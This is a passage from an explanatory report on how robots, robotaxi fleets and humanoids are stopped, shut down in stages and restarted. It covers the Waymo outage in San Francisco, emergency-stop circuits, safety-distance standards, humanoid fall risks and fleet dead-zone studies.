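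Koopman's call for an earlier suspension is sound, as long as the cars can get off the road. In the queue example, an operator that halts new trips after ten minutes has 600 requests waiting, compared with 1,800 after half an hour. Waymo was still taking passengers at 4 p.m. and did not stop until 6 p.m. However, a suspension does not help cars that are already stuck, and the others still have to cross dark intersections to reach their depots. It also leaves people with fewer ways to travel, and the blackout had already halted public transport in several neighbourhoods, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Finishing trips in progress while refusing new ones is better for passengers than an immediate stop, and Waymo says that most active trips did finish.

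Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra assistants would have shortened the queue for remote help during the December outage. They would be of little use after an earthquake that also destroyed the mobile masts, when the cars would need to get out of the way on their own.

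### The hearing in March 2026

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo on 2 March. The company apologised and took responsibility for the communication gaps. It said it had given its hotline staff more training, set up a triage system for urgent problems, improved its staffing for large incidents and changed the software across the fleet. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said Waymo could now tell all the cars in a region about an outage, so they would not need to contact a remote assistant at a dark traffic signal.

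Jain's change is the most promising because it reduces the number of requests, and in the queue example a 30% cut was enough to prevent any backlog. However, it applies only to dark signals. Cars that meet flooded streets, fallen trees or a crowd will still request help, and the outage notice will not prevent those requests.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, could not tell the supervisors how many people the company had added to handle surges. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives also declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or say when capacity would increase. Waymo had published the numbers of assistants and cars two weeks earlier, so it is odd that they withheld the ratio. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which would have kept cars away from fires, but Cooper would not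 commit to this at the hearing.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the dispatcher's 53-minute hold with a state law, due to apply from July 2026, under which first responders must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A separate team for the hotline would help Waymo meet the limit, since calls from firefighters would no longer compete with requests from cars. But the fire department told the hearing that even after a firefighter reaches a remote operator, the operator sometimes cannot move the stalled car, so the crew has to. Supervisor Myrna Melgar concluded that Waymo's support was adequate for ordinary days but not for a disaster.

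### The same problem without a blackout

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds and traffic. The traffic signals were working, so the software change for outages could not help. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several cars stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not get through, and some removals took three to four hours. Shuttle buses were stuck in the same traffic.

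Published accounts do not show whether remote assistance was overloaded again. If batteries did run flat, remote advice could not have moved those cars, and the number of tow trucks that could reach them would have limited the recovery. An operator that removes one bottleneck may run into another, so it needs to know how much its remote assistants, hotline and recovery crews can each handle when all three are busy.

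Lurie had supported Waymo's expansion, but in July he asked California to make robotaxi companies prove that they can cope with such conditions. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), he wants tests of whether they can clear disabled cars quickly, change routes during an emergency, share live data with the city and withstand a surge in traffic and demand. The surge test would most closely resemble the December failure. It would be informative only if it included enough simultaneous requests for help to fill the queue, because Waymo would probably have passed a 20-car trial even under its old procedures.

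Fast Company's investigation, published late in 2026, suggests that Waymo cars still burden San Francisco day to day. According to GSMinfo's summary of it, the city's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with the cars, and the emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month, including traffic jams and cars in bicycle lanes. Cummings estimates that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

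Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities. If it still had about 70 assistants on duty, each would be responsible for 57 cars instead of 43. That may be manageable on an ordinary day if the cars request help less often than they did. The mayor's office believes that robotaxis do well in normal conditions and fail in unusual ones, and it now uses geofences to keep them away from large events. Cars still got stuck on 4 July, when a geofence was in place.

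## The emergency stop on a single robot

A worker caught by a robot arm needs someone in the same room to stop it right away, so factories fit an emergency stop, usually a red mushroom-shaped button, on or near the machine. This works well if the machine is harmless without power, but a humanoid falls over when it loses power, so stopping it this way can create a new danger.

### From the button to the brakes

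While the robot runs, a small current flows through closed contacts behind the emergency stop button. Pressing the button forces the contacts open, which interrupts the current and stops the robot. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot too. If the button closed a circuit instead, nobody would notice a cut cable until an emergency, when pressing the button would do nothing.

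The signal from the emergency stop button bypasses the main controller, which plans the robot's movements and may be the part that has failed. It goes to a separate safety controller, generally over two circuits. If only one circuit opens, perhaps because the contacts in the other have stuck, the safety controller still stops the robot and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. It cuts the power by opening two contactors, heavy switches wired in series in the motors' power supply, so that one is enough if the other jams. On a typical robot arm, springs apply the brakes and only electric power holds them open, so the brakes engage when the power is cut.

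Once pressed, the emergency stop button stays down until somebody twists or pulls it out. Even then, the robot must not move until a person confirms, with a separate reset, that the danger is over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, trace this ban on automatic restarts to two international standards, ISO 13850 on emergency stops and IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines.

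The position of the reset control also matters, because a worker inside the fence who could reach it might restart the robot while standing next to it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, therefore covers how far such controls must be from anyone inside the guarded area. Distance does not help if a colleague outside presses reset without seeing the person behind the machine. To prevent this, many factories have each worker lock the power switch off with a personal padlock before going in.

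The electrical part of this chain is very reliable. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference circuit with an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. This rate meets the strictest of five performance levels, but 100,000 such circuits would still produce about six dangerous failures a year. The safety controller and its modules account for two-thirds of the estimated rate, the contactors for a fifth and the button for the rest. Under a different standard, the estimated rate for the same circuit is about 70% higher, so the figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting failures. They also exclude worn brakes and people who press the button too late.

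### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine. | A conveyor motor loses power and the belt runs to a halt. |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, and then the power goes off. | A robot arm slows down along its planned path before its contactors open. |
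| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control, and the power stays on. | An arm pauses while a worker loads a part, and its motors hold it in position. |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, but it leaves the motors powered, so they could start moving again if the controller failed.

A category 0 stop isn't always the safest choice, because removing the power at once can make a stop take longer. Suppose an arm carries a grinding disc that coasts for 20 seconds without power, but its motor can brake the disc in two seconds. A category 0 stop keeps the disc spinning 18 seconds longer. It can also take the arm off its planned path, because the joints brake at different rates, and the arm may hit something it would otherwise have missed.

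A Category 1 stop avoids both problems but relies on the motor drives to slow the arm. A timer in the safety circuit therefore cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped. If the delay is half a second and a drive fails to respond to the stop command, an arm moving at 2 metres per second can travel another metre before the power is cut.

### Why other safeguards come first

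Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and cannot replace them. For example, a factory may not remove the fence around a robot arm and install more stop buttons instead. The fence protects workers even when nobody is paying attention, while extra buttons only shorten the time it takes to reach one.

The emergency stop button is still necessary because guards and sensors cover only the dangers the designer foresaw. If a stack of pallets collapses against a running arm, a worker can see that the arm should stop even though no sensor has reacted.

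Automatic safeguards have a timing problem of their own. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, detects a worker's hand almost immediately, but the arm behind it needs time to stop. The curtain therefore has to stand far enough away that the arm is at rest before the hand arrives. ISO 13855 long gave the distance as

**S = K × T + C**

where

- S is the minimum distance in millimetres between the curtain and the danger zone
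- K is the speed of the approaching person, which the standard sets at 2,000 millimetres per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for a walking body
- T is the time in seconds from the moment the curtain reacts until the machine has stopped
- C is the distance that a hand can reach through the curtain before the curtain reacts.

For a fine-meshed light curtain, C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

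Suppose a curtain detects objects 30 millimetres wide, and the arm behind it stops within 0.3 seconds of the curtain's reaction. C is 8 × 16 = 128 millimetres. At hand speed, S is 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 millimetres. When the result is more than 500 millimetres, the standard lets the engineer recalculate with the walking speed, as long as the final distance is at least 500. The new distance is 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 millimetres. If the brakes later wear and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, S rises to 768 millimetres. The curtain looks the same but is now 16 centimetres too close.

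ISO replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. The new formula, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

K has the same two values as before. DDS replaces C and now depends on whether a person could reach over, through or under the protective field, as Controls, Drives & Automation explains. Z adds distance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If DDS is still 128 millimetres in the example and the engineer sets Z at 50, the curtain must be 658 millimetres away. T must be the longest of ten measured stops (or a calculated value with a tolerance added), and S can never be less than 100 millimetres.

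The new edition also deals with machines that move towards the person. Suppose a cart travels at 1 metre per second, its safety system responds in 0.1 seconds and it then brakes for half a second. The cart travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking. In the same 0.6 seconds, a person walks 0.96 metres towards it. The cart's scanner therefore has to detect people at least 1.31 metres ahead, plus DDS and Z.

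These distances protect people who are walking. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 90 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to stop, and would reach the arm before it stopped. ISO also excludes risks from "gravity falls" and broken mechanical parts.

### What the button leaves undone

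An emergency stop cuts power to the motors but does not remove the energy already stored in the machine. A compressed spring stays compressed, a pressurised air cylinder keeps pushing, and the capacitors in a motor drive can hold a dangerous voltage for minutes. Lifting a 20-kilogram casting to a height of 1.5 metres stores about 290 joules, which are released if the arm's brake slips and the casting falls. Before technicians reach into a machine, they therefore have to disconnect the supply, release the air and prop up anything that could fall. They cannot rely on the emergency stop instead, because a colleague can reset it.

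Cutting all power can also make a robot drop its load. A gripper that holds a sheet of glass by suction loses its grip soon after the vacuum pump stops. A designer can prevent this by leaving the pump on when the motors lose power, or by fitting a valve that keeps the vacuum in. A gripper that closes by spring force holds without power, but someone then has to open it by hand to release the load or a trapped finger.

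If a robot arm has pinned a person against a wall, the emergency stop may keep them there, because the brakes hold the arm in place while it is still pressing. Colleagues can release the brakes by hand, but a raised arm may then drop onto the person, so they have to support it first. They can also reset the robot and drive it away slowly, but they may choose the wrong direction. Both methods take practice, and a person who cannot breathe has only a few minutes.

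Sometimes nobody can reach the stop button. The engineers in Beijing may have been unable to get past the humanoid's thrashing limbs, and a person working alone may have both arms trapped. Technicians who work close to a moving arm often carry a control unit with a switch they must hold halfway down. The robot stops if they let go or squeeze harder, as people tend to do in a fright. The switch protects the technician without requiring them to decide to stop the robot, but it doesn't protect a colleague who walks in from the other side.

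A person within reach of the stop button may also hesitate. Suppose that a stop halts production for 40 minutes and that nine out of ten odd movements turn out to be harmless. An operator who knows this will want to watch for another second or two before pressing the button, and in the tenth case those seconds may be the only time available to prevent an accident. Operators will wait even longer if a manager asks them to justify every needless stop. The cheapest remedy is to shorten the restart, because an operator who loses only two minutes has much less reason to hesitate.

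### Wireless stops

A mobile robot cannot trail a cable, so it often has a wireless stop as well as a button on its body. As with the closed contacts, the robot stops when a signal ends, so the transmitter continually signals that all is well. If it sent a message only when someone pressed it, a flat battery could disable the stop without anyone knowing until they needed it.

PROFIsafe, the industrial protocol that Ding and colleagues used, adds a number and a checksum to every message and runs a watchdog timer. If a program freezes and keeps resending an old message, the receiver can tell from the number.

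A robot that stops when wireless messages fail to arrive will sometimes stop unnecessarily. Suppose a message is due every 40 milliseconds, the robot stops if five in a row are missing, and the network loses one message in 100. If the losses were independent, the robot would stop unnecessarily about once in 13 years of continuous operation. But real losses come in bursts, for instance when the robot passes behind a steel rack, and every burst longer than a fifth of a second stops it.

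In a hall with two robots and two identical handheld transmitters, someone may also grab the wrong transmitter and stop the wrong robot. A wired button avoids this because it is fixed to its machine, which is a good reason to keep one on the robot's body.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

A humanoid is not fail-passive, so it topples when its motors lose power. The energy that a fall releases is the robot's weight times the height of its centre of mass. For a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, this is

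**70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules**

A 5-kilogram weight would have to fall more than 12 metres to release as much energy. This energy estimate is slightly too high because the centre of mass ends up some way above the floor, and not all of the energy would go into a person underneath. But a head or shoulder can still strike hard. If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a stiff pole from a lean of 5 degrees, its head hits the floor about 1.3 seconds later at more than 7 metres per second. Anyone closer than the robot's height is in danger, and most people could not get clear in time.

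The alternative is to stop the robot while keeping it standing, with the balance controller still running. Ding and colleagues call this an active safe state. Unlike a parked arm, a standing humanoid needs working sensors, software and motors, and a charged battery, to stay where it is. If one of these fails, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who stopped it and then walked up to it.

A humanoid can tip over if it brakes too hard, so it has to stop as fast as it can without falling. The time this takes depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one leg in the air it generally has to put that foot down first, so a safety engineer has to plan for the longer stopping time.

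Taking away a robot's authority to act therefore has to be separate from physically stopping it, although a factory arm combines the two. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for monitoring robots in service, makes this separation. A humanoid could immediately lose its authority to carry out tasks but keep the power it needs to stand.

### The 2026 feasibility study

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop can be certified under existing standards. They set up a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid walked between two stations and moved a one-inch cube. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The cell also had an ordinary emergency stop button.

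Both devices send signals to a safety controller, which sends a stop command to the robot by wireless PROFIsafe. A second program, on the robot's own computer, receives the command and signals the walking software to halt. The robot then stands still and balances until a person resets the system from a control panel. It also stops this way if the signal is lost or if it walks through the curtain. The cell has no contactors to cut the robot's power. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but the researchers left the scanner out of their safety case because they had no evidence of how reliably it works.

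They broke the reaction time down into steps, using data sheets, settings and measurements.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects someone | 11 |
| The safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 |
| The command travels by radio | 30–39 (192 at most) |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| The robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 |

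The longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, and the study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. Both figures assume that the radio works normally. If the command takes the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog timer allows, the total is 1.27 seconds, which is a better worst-case figure.

The robot accounts for about nine-tenths of the delay, so the light curtain has to stand far away. Ding and colleagues give no figure for S, but at walking speed K × T alone comes to about 1.8 metres, or 2 metres with the longer radio delay. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the cell. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, which adds to the distance unless its program keeps it away from that side. A factory that wanted a humanoid to save floor space might lose much of that saving.

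The researchers planned eight kinds of test, including someone stepping through the curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. So far they have published trial results only for a lost signal. They switched off the radio's access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot stopped without falling, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

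That is encouraging, but after only 12 successes, the robot's true fall rate in such stops could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The G1 is also a small humanoid, about half the weight of the robot in the fall example. The team has not yet measured how far the robot travels before it stops at different speeds, how often it stops needlessly or how many lost messages the radio link can tolerate.

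The study states that it does not certify the complete stop. The light curtain, button and safety controller are standard products, and engineers can calculate their failure rates, although the team has not yet done so for this cell. The robot's computer is ordinary hardware with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails or how it behaves when it does. The certified parts can therefore guarantee that the controller sends a stop command, but not that the robot is standing still a second later.

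The category of this stop is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1. Under IEC 60204-1 it looks more like category 2, because the motors stay powered while the robot stands, and an emergency stop is not allowed to be category 2. A humanoid could meet category 1 if it halted, sat or lay down, and only then lost power. The study does not establish whether or when the G1's power goes off.

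One proposed approach is a neural network that continually predicts whether the robot could still stop safely and triggers the stop before that becomes impossible. This could prevent many falls. But the network's prediction is a probability learned from data, and the standards require a verifiable failure rate.

Siemens makes the cell's safety controller and radio equipment, so the study is not independent. But the study's main conclusion hardly favours the company's products, because the gap it describes is in a part Siemens does not supply.

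### Standards and laws in preparation

Existing standards for robot arms and driverless factory carts treat a machine as safe once it has stopped or lost power. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* page listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage. Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the American trade association A3, gave May 2028 as the target publication date, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and she called the three-year schedule fast for a standard.

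The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The humanoid in Beijing, reportedly under remote control at a public show, would probably have been excluded for both reasons. Another standard, for testing how well legged robots walk, came out in July 2026, but ISO's *Robotics* (2026) summary states that it is not meant for verifying safety.

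On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued guidelines that call for a way to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation by hand, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The same week, the industry ministry published a plan for nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including electrical and mechanical safety. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafters have 18 months, so the texts should be ready at about the same time as ISO's. One of the standards will require a button that immediately switches off the robot's emotional mode, but not its motors.

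The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), on machinery, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says there is no transition period, so the date a robot goes on the market determines which rules it has to meet.

The published summaries leave it less clear whether the EU's AI Act also applies to such robots. An amendment in force since July 2026 changed how the act treats machinery. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the change as a delay until August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, machines with AI components now have to meet only their own sector's safety rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* also reports that machinery is out of the act's high-risk regime, and that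 the European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

If the latter two are right, the gap especially affects humanoids. A learned balance controller that keeps a stopped robot upright is arguably a safety component. Until the Commission acts, the controller's manufacturer would have to meet the general requirements for safe machinery but no AI-specific ones, such as rules on the quality of the training data.

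## Shutting down in stages and restarting

A staged shutdown takes a robot or fleet out of operation in ordered steps instead of all at once. A robot arm that stops in its cell can usually stay there until a technician arrives, but a driverless car, drone or humanoid often cannot be left where it stops. The operator of such a robot needs a plan for where it should stop, what it should finish first and who may start it again.

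### Why the safe state depends on place and task

For a driverless car, the danger of a stop depends on the place, the way there and the length of the wait. Roughly,

**risk of a stop = risk of getting there + risk per minute at the stopping place × minutes until someone clears it**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car stopped in the fast lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of a collision, and a recovery crew needs 30 minutes. The total risk is about 3%. If the car instead drives to the hard shoulder with a faulty sensor, it has a 1 in 500 chance of crashing on the way and a 1 in 20,000 chance per minute of a collision there, or about 0.35% in total. Stopping in the lane would be safer only if someone could clear the car within about two minutes. But if the fault raises the chance of crashing on the way to 1 in 20, the car should stop where it is.

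A drone uses up its battery while it waits. If it has six minutes of power left and needs four to reach an empty field, its operator has two minutes to decide. If a motor is failing, the operator may not have even those two minutes, and landing on the nearest clear ground is better than flying to the field.

When a robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, how it should shut down depends more on the task than on the place. If its arms go slack, the patient falls, and if they lock, a frail person is left hanging until help comes. A robot that is 8 seconds from the wheelchair and 15 from the bed should generally finish the transfer, but it should return the patient to the bed if the fault is that it can no longer locate the wheelchair.

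### The minimal risk condition

European rules require a driverless car to stop when its driving system can no longer cope, reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or gets stuck. Kröger and Brettin (2026) explain in *Automated vehicles* that the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, which is meant to end in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state introduced earlier.

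A minimal risk condition is the least dangerous state available at that moment, which may still be very dangerous, for example on a bridge with no hard shoulder. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that brakes to a halt without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

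Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, object that the idea assumes that less movement means less risk and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in the same city reportedly stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Tandon and colleagues drew these cases from news reports and public records and did not count the stops that caused no trouble, so the cases cannot show how often a stop goes wrong.

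One proposal is for cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and firefighters, which could save minutes at an emergency scene. However, a car that obeys anyone in a reflective vest is easy to hijack, so it would need a way to check who is giving the instruction.

The requirement also mostly stops applying once the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have stopped, from flash ice to violent passengers, and the right next step depends on the reason. A car halted by a local fog bank can wait for the fog to lift. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies could perhaps drive slowly to a garage, but the rules do not cover such partial failures.

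### What process plants and railways add

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares several industries that have had to stop dangerous machinery in a particular order for much longer than robotics has. A chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, so cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or gas leak the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance and build it in layers. If the operators do not respond to an alarm, sensors trigger an automatic shutdown. If that fails, there are relief valves, and walls to contain a release.

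Robots can use the same approach, with a written order of steps and a separate layer that acts when the one before it fails. In plant safety systems, a loss of power or signal usually moves the plant towards its safe state. This default suits only fail-passive robots.

Someone also has to start the shutdown sequence. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed the high pressure to a long-standing problem with water in the pipes. A toxic chemical was causing the pressure, and four workers died. In response to a refinery fire in 2012, California now requires refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A warehouse could easily copy this rule, which would help because the person who sees a cart stray can seldom halt the fleet.

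On a railway, a train that stops becomes an obstacle for the next one. An 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled London train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed with caution and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The walk takes about 15 minutes, while a train at 60 miles per hour covers the distance in 45 seconds, so the method became impractical as trains got faster. Crews later connected the two rails with a wire clip, which makes the signalling system register the track as occupied and change the signals behind the train to danger without anyone having to make a decision.

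Similarly, a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane could mark the street as blocked on the fleet's shared map, so that other cars avoid it instead of joining the jam. The marking should expire or need confirmation after a few minutes, because a faulty car could otherwise close streets that are clear.

Railways also learned to delay some stops. If a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers need to know that someone has noticed the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, the passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. So if a passenger presses the stop button in a robotaxi and it drives on to a safer place, it should immediately tell the passenger where it is going.

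A stopped machine must also stay stopped. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held by its air brakes and too few hand brakes. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the engine down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The pressure slowly leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A robot would have the same weakness if its parked state depended on power that a stranger might reasonably switch off. A humanoid that needs its balance controller to stay standing has this weakness, so it should sit or lie down before anyone leaves it unattended.

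### Two proposed sequences for robots

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a five-step fallback ladder for a robot that meets a situation it cannot handle. The robot

1. secures anything it is holding
2. announces its status
3. withdraws to a safe position
4. notifies the person responsible for it
5. waits for a human to intervene.

A hospital robot that finds a corridor blocked while delivering lunch would steady the tray, tell people nearby that it has stopped, back up against the wall, send a message to the ward and wait. Each step is simple enough to test on its own. Under the proposal, a robot that gets out of trouble by luck instead of following the steps counts as having failed.

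Withdrawing before notifying the nurse could delay help. If the robot needs a minute to withdraw and a nurse needs three minutes to arrive, notifying the nurse first saves a minute, and the robot can send the message while it moves. The last step also has no time limit, so the robot could wait for help indefinitely. The Waymo cars that queued for remote assistants in San Francisco had the same weakness. A robot holding a patient cannot withdraw, but ARC would allow such tasks only under live supervision, so somebody should already be in the room.

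ARC-2, the follow-up paper, deals better with a robot that is in the middle of a task. Eide and Holt separate permission to operate from the physical stop, so a robot that loses its permission while moving a patient does not have to stop immediately. Their protocol has six steps.

| Step | What it would mean for a robot lifting a patient |
|---|---|
| Switch to fallback control | The robot loses its full permission and may only finish this lift. |
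| Reduce speed and autonomy | It moves more slowly and no longer changes its own plan. |
| Reach a safe intermediate state | It lowers the patient into the wheelchair or back onto the bed. |
| Hand over to a person | It calls a qualified carer and reports what went wrong. |
| Controlled stop | If no carer comes within the time allowed, it stops in a controlled way, with or without cutting the power afterwards. |
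| Emergency stop | After a collision or a breach of its force limit, it may have to lose power at once, whatever it is doing. |

The emergency stop can override the other five, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind them. A robot could exceed its force limit because a patient has slipped and is hanging from one arm. Cutting the power would lock the joints of a robot on a fixed base, but a humanoid would topple with the patient. The protocol does not specify which breaches justify cutting the power, so the designer would have to decide in advance.

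Eide and Holt propose both sequences but have not tested either on robots or in simulation, and they say they lack the data to set time limits for the steps. The thresholds in ARC are also unvalidated suggestions. For example, before a robot with limited autonomy could earn a lasting authorisation in a care home, it would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needs help twice that often would still have about a 41% chance of passing. Eide and Holt also work for Wybe Labs, which developed the certification and authorisation schemes that ARC relies on, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

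### Closing off part of a fleet

When one automated cart in a warehouse fails, the operator often stops all of them. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, October 2026) simulated an alternative. The control system draws a rectangle around the faulty cart, fallen object or spill and announces it as a dead zone. Carts keep moving if their planned routes do not cross the zone. Any cart already inside must stay there, even if it seems to work, because nobody yet knows what is wrong in that area.

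The study compares two ways of handling the carts that are heading for the zone. In basic handling, each one drives on until it enters the zone and stops there. With escaping, each one follows the edge of the zone anticlockwise and rejoins its old route on the other side. A detour makes carts late or early, so they could run into others that are on schedule. To rule this out, the planner keeps all carts far apart from the start:

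**minimum separation = 2 × number of cells around the zone + 1**

A zone of one cell has eight cells around it, so any two carts must always stay at least 17 cells apart. For a zone of three by three cells, the minimum is 33. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that escaping carts cannot collide at these distances, and they also tested about half and a quarter of that spacing.

Each setting was run 30 times on a 50-by-50 grid for 1,000 time steps, and the dead zone appeared at step 246 on average. These are the approximate results for a fleet of 15 carts.

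| Response | Jobs finished, zone of 1 cell | Jobs finished, zone of 9 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide stop | 50 | 50 |
| Basic handling | 210 | 210 |
| Escaping, full spacing | 74 | 38 |
| Escaping, about half the spacing | 120 | 75 |
| Escaping, about a quarter of the spacing | 160 | 125 |

Without any incident, the fleet would have finished about 225 jobs. Basic handling lost one or two carts per incident and 10 to 16 jobs, whereas escaping lost at most the one cart that was already inside. But full spacing left room for only about five of the 15 carts on the grid at a time, even before an incident occurred.

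Ogorelysheva and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the fleet-wide stop performs worst on every measure. With the largest zone, a fleet that shut down a quarter of the way through finished 50 jobs, while the fleet that could escape under full spacing finished 38.

The fleet-wide stop also lasted until the end of the simulation, about three-quarters of the running time, so the study assumed the length of the downtime rather than measuring it. At 225 jobs per 1,000 steps, the 10 to 16 jobs lost under basic handling correspond to a complete stop of roughly 45 to 70 steps (a single job takes about 70). If staff can pick up a fallen box and restart the fleet that quickly, stopping every robot loses no more jobs than a dead zone, but the dead zone is clearly better when the repair takes hours.

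The tightest spacing led to a collision in one of the 30 runs with 25 carts. Half the spacing produced no collisions, but 30 runs without a collision in one setting are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 10% per run. The proof also does not count collisions inside the zone. Under basic handling, a second cart may drive into a one-cell zone that already holds the first. If the problem is a fire, as at Andover, each arriving cart adds fuel.

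In the simulation, carts move at one speed and receive orders without delay, and there are no people or forklifts on the floor. A real technician would have to walk to the faulty cart through lanes where other carts are still driving, so the operator would also need to close a path to the zone. The researchers do not specify how the isolated carts get back to work. They present dead zones as an addition to the emergency stop, which European standards require on every driverless industrial truck. Earlier research that they cite found that fleet-wide stops can cause collisions between carts.

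### Permission to restart

The rules for getting a driverless car moving again are sparse and not entirely consistent. According to Kröger and Brettin, a fully automated car in the EU may leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. An international standard from 2024 always requires a human. In Germany, a remote operator may approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car cannot resume by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

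These differences are minor for a single car. But if 400 cars have stopped and each of ten operators needs two minutes per car, the last car waits 80 minutes for permission. Under the Swiss rule, a driver would have to travel to every car that cannot resume by itself. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes, because they have to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly after long periods with little to do.

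Aviation offers a stricter model. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing. It set no return date, and when it lifted the order in November 2020, each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly again. Perez points out that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the end of the accident investigation. A fleet operator could likewise let robots finish tasks they cannot safely abandon, then check each robot before returning it to service.

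ARC-2 also includes a recovery path. A suspended robot first works in a mode where a person confirms every consequential action, then under full supervision for a set period. An audit of the cause and the repair follows, and a robot that has lost its authorisation altogether must also be recertified. Eide and Holt argue that without such a path, operators would have a reason to hide problems instead of fixing them. Their argument also counts against a rule in their own ARC paper, which would automatically suspend a robot after any near miss. Staff may stop reporting near misses if they know a report will take the robot out of service, and the operator would then lose some of its best early warnings.

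### A worked shutdown of a city robotaxi fleet

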